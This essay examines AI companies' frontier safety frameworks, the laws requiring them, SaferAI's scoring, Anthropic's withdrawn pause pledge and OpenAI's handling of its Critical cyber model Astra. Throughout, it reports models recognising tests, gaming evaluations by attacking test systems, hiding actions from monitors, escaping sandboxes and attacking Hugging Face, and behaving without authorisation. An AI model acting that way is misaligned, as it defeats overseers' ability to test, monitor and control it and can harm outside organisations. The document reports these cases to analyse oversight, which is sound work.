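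On 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind published its framework, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more joined later. The companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each would set its own thresholds above which it considered a risk intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not. Nobody could penalise a company for breaking these promises.

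Even so, the commitments spread the practice well beyond three laboratories. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found published frameworks from 12 companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. They listed six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral AI and Inflection AI. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

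Governments then began to build frameworks into law. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks", meaning roughly the most capable ones. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Signatories must consider four dangers, any of which developers could leave out under the Seoul commitments: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Meta declined to sign the code but is still subject to the Act.

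California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who report dangers. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Under the EU's AI Act, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

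Other states also took up the subject, New York with its RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. From January 2027, the New York law will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law is closer to California's, which relies mainly on disclosure.

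One weakness of California's approach is that fining companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to make fewer, or to word them so loosely that nobody can prove a violation. Promising to pause, for example, carries a legal risk that promising to "consider" a pause does not. But developers can't easily stay silent, because the law requires them to publish something and can penalise false statements.

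### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, measured how much the 12 companies had committed to. They scored each framework against 65 criteria, mostly adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% if it met the highest possible standard, and firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

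Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic. OpenAI scored 33% and Google DeepMind 20%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best answer to each criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have improved a lot without developing anything new.

Risk analysis was the weakest area. Combining the best answers from all 12 companies would have produced a score of only 39%. The main problem was that the companies seldom stated how much risk they would accept. They used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them, and all scored below 25% on this point. A company that promises to keep AI risk "acceptable" can decide what that means after it has seen the results, whereas an aircraft regulator can specify how rarely a part may fail.

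The companies also scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody had listed in advance. Loss of control had prompted many of the early measures, but the safeguards against it were badly underdeveloped and often only described research still to be done. On governance, the median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was 0%, and seven companies scored zero for internal audit. This is strange, because banks and other large companies have had both for decades. The best governance answers would have scored 75%, against a median of 20%.

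Stelling and colleagues' percentages measure what companies had written, not what they did or how well their safeguards worked, so a careful company with a short document could score lower than a careless one with a long document. The researchers took their standard from industries that had decades to learn from accidents, and they describe it as aspirational. The scoring also involves judgement. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind here but much lower in another assessment, which looked at more than the frameworks. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%. The scores predate the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks.

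A framework with a low score may still be better than the early measures. Google's 2018 principles would have scored zero on most criteria about thresholds and testing, because they had neither. SaferAI's results show that companies adopted the structure of risk management faster than its substance. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks were better suited to helping companies improve their own practice than to holding them accountable.

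### Tests that a model can recognise

Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and called this an expansion of the industry's commitments. They noted that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to require some practices by law.

Their finding about tests is more worrying for the design as a whole, because every later step in a framework depends on the test result. It has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. If a model wrongly appears to be below the threshold, the company can follow its rules exactly and still release it without the safeguards it needs.

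"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" warned in 2016 that a capable system might recognise a trip wire and avoid it. Anthropic's first policy raised the same possibility for a misaligned model at ASL-4, and Google DeepMind now treats the ability to evade oversight as a separate threshold. But the company still has to detect that ability with tests, and a model that can evade oversight may be able to hide that it can.

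## Have the later frameworks bound companies more firmly than the early promises did?

A rule binds a company only if the company follows it even when it would gain more by breaking it. For about their first year, the safety frameworks placed little burden on the companies that wrote them, because few models came near the thresholds. That changed in 2025 and 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both built models that might have crossed a threshold.

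### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic's policy worked roughly as intended in May 2025. The company was not sure whether its newest models had reached ASL-3, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. These included classifiers, which are programs that block requests and answers that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic later wrote that the policy had pushed it to develop these defences and that their cost was reasonable.

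The pledge to pause could have cost far more. In the original wording, which PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes, Anthropic had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. It is not known ever to have done so under that rule. On 24 February 2026 it removed the pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the most significant update yet. Anthropic gave three reasons:

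- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.
- **Slow governments.** Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Politicians had instead turned towards competitiveness and growth.
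- **Safeguards that one company cannot build.** The higher safety levels might require protection against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called that standard of security "currently not possible".

Uncertainty about the tests is a weak reason for dropping the pledge, because Anthropic had dealt with the same uncertainty in 2025 by assuming the worst and could have kept doing so. The third reason is much stronger. If no company could meet the standard alone, the pledge might have required Anthropic to stop for years while its competitors continued. Transformer headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses*, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

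Anthropic could have kept the pledge and defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy, and withdrawing the pledge openly was more honest. But Anthropic had already addressed competition in 2023, when it wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable. It changed the rule before any model reached the higher levels, so it never had to choose between pausing and breaking the pledge.

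Anthropic describes the goals in the new version's roadmap as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". It must publish risk reports every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports under certain conditions, which none of Anthropic's models met when the policy took effect.

People disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken a promise. An employee defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments, including if other developers made no similar ones. The employee accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy meant "binding ourselves to the mast". One critic, replying to the post on LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way, and that he should hold the company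 to it.

The employee is right about the text, but the critic has the better point about the promise, since people who heard those assurances had no reason to check the policy for a way out. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz credited the old policy with better safeguards and with influencing other companies and the law. He thought Anthropic was now basically giving up on firm barriers to release and would rely on arguments it found reasonable.

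### OpenAI's first Critical model

Six months later, OpenAI faced its hardest test under a written threshold. OpenAI's rules class a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. At that level, the rules require safeguards even during development.

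On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from early tests that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Many of those tasks were still on hold eleven days later. OpenAI also began to monitor every use of Astra with tools. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

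Astra then scored 100% on a public benchmark for attacking known flaws. Because it might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI declared the model Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

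OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. The public could use the model, but at first only a small group of testers could use its advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards might block legitimate work by mistake.

OpenAI's evidence for the safeguards was partly reassuring. In one test, it gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the systems around the test. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. In another test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier model. OpenAI relied on other layers, such as classifiers, to catch the requests Astra didn't refuse, about one in twelve.

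The rule does not specify how many may get through. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decided that its safeguards did. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's leaders make that decision, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI had promised to involve government agencies and outside safety organisations in testing Astra, but the rule gave none of them a veto.

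Even so, this is the best example in the frameworks' favour. OpenAI had defined the danger more than a year earlier, looked for it, and accepted delays and a large computing bill after finding it. Nobody had to leak anything or organise a petition, as Google's employees did over Project Maven.

### The pauses after the incidents

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

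In August OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the attack and the early results from Astra. In September it linked the two-week pause only to the attack. The September account seems more accurate, because the first restrictions came before anyone had concluded that Astra might be Critical. The incident also exposed a gap in the framework, which required safeguards during development only for Critical models. The models that attacked Hugging Face were below that level, since Astra was not involved and was the first model OpenAI classed as Critical.

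On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the earlier upgrades had proved insufficient. This time OpenAI told teams of its agents to try to escape. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them leave their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days.

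OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume training. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found weaknesses in its internal systems during a trial review, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October.

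In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company needed to balance the model's ability against unauthorised behaviour. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI used the model as an example of taking more time to meet "our safety standards". Those standards could be the framework's rule for Critical models, since OpenAI interprets it as covering a model's own unauthorised actions, or the stricter requirements that the company was still writing. Either way, OpenAI held the model back mainly because of how it behaved, while the thresholds measure what a model is able to do.

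Anthropic also slowed down. After its models broke into three organisations during tests, it said in a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the first stage of training for its next model would start in January instead of November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as saying that no particular incident had caused the delay, and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The delay will continue if safety work has not progressed enough by January. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work.

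Amodei called the six-week delay substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares, listed on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although newly listed shares can move for many reasons. Anthropic had removed the rule that might have required a delay nine months before this one.

| Decision | Written threshold? | What prompted it | Who checked |
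|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic applies ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Yes | Uncertain test results | Anthropic |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February 2026 | It removed one | Competition, unclear tests, slow governments | Its board had to approve changes |
| OpenAI pauses some work on Astra, August 2026 | Yes | Test results | OpenAI |
| OpenAI pauses training for two weeks, summer 2026 | Partly | The attack on Hugging Face, then Astra's results | OpenAI |
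| OpenAI limits Astra's cyber abilities, September 2026 | Yes | Test results | OpenAI, overseen by a board committee |
| OpenAI pauses training for 11 days, September 2026 | None cited | An escape | OpenAI; METR and Redwood had not verified earlier repairs |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Unclear | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | OpenAI |
| Anthropic delays training, November 2026 | No | Amodei's wish for a higher standard | Anthropic |

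The influence of public pressure is harder to trace than that of the incidents. In a September essay, Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the November announcement as part of a sequel to that essay. A company that asks its competitors and Congress for restraint needs to show restraint itself, which may have influenced the timing, but there is no direct evidence of this.

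### A visible retreat, but was it a costly one?

One defence of the frameworks is that a company can't quietly abandon a threshold it has published. Anthropic's withdrawal fits this, since anyone could compare the old and new texts, critics could quote the company's words back to it, and Anthropic had to explain itself at length. OpenAI's definition of Critical would also have made it awkward to release Astra without comment once its testers had seen what the model could do. By contrast, nobody outside Google and DeepMind has seen the reported agreement on who would control AGI, so outsiders can't tell whether Google broke it.

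There is much less evidence that abandoning a promise harms a company. Nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record. It may have lost trust among people who care about safety, including some it wants to hire, but nobody has measured that. The pledge lasted less than two and a half years, while Google's 2018 weapons pledge, which had no tests or thresholds, lasted more than six.

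The opposing view is that companies still write these rules themselves and can change them when they like. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its framework during the Astra decision. So far the changes have mostly made it stricter. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document their safeguards before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November it was training its most advanced models without live internet access and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release.

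However, OpenAI announced these requirements in blog posts while the new framework was still unfinished. The posts on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November do not include a finished version. On 29 October, the company published new rules for how its models should behave, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, but those are a separate document. Until the framework includes the new practices, OpenAI could drop them without amending it.

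Both views are partly right because they apply to different situations. The frameworks bound OpenAI and Anthropic when compliance meant better safeguards, extra computing or some weeks of delay, which is more than most of the early promises achieved. When compliance might have meant falling behind permanently, Anthropic changed the rule before it had to comply, and no other developer has yet shown that it would do better.

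### Checks from outside

If companies can rewrite their own rules, the laws that now require frameworks ought to matter more. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. By the start of December, neither the EU's law nor California's was known to have led to a fine over a safety framework. That is unsurprising for such new laws, but it means nobody knows how a regulator or court will interpret a vague promise.

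OpenAI and Anthropic have also written separate documents for these laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties in California and the EU, while its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic has a similar compliance document alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Keeping the documents separate makes each company's legal duties clearer, but it may also leave the most ambitious promises with the least legal force, because a regulator will probably start with the document written for the law.

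Regulators also need to be able to check whether companies comply. The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, compared 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), using public information up to the end of August. Most had suitable institutions but were weaker at testing models and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The comparison doesn't cover how well the published arrangements work, so the real position could be better or worse.

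On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it.

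The accord may have had some effect. On 16 November OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its work, and said this fulfilled its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire but thought the terms fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, checking whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. They will see unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, far more than any of the early advisory boards is known to have seen.

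Apollo will publish its conclusions. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms make it difficult for OpenAI to suppress an unfavourable finding, though an employee's warning might never be published if there are no documents to support it.

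Both companies now want rules that would bind their competitors too. In his November essay, Amodei calls for a law to block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This is close to the rule Anthropic dropped in February, but everyone would have to follow it. The proposal is consistent with Anthropic's argument that no company can sustain such a rule alone.

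InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that Altman and Greg Brockman had proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a limit, but OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI wrote that its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

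OpenAI wants to base them mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten each time, its perplexity is 10, and a better model scores lower. The measure is precise and takes little computation, but laboratories divide text into different units and test on different material, so their scores are hard to compare. It also misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged. OpenAI has published its models' scores over time, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.
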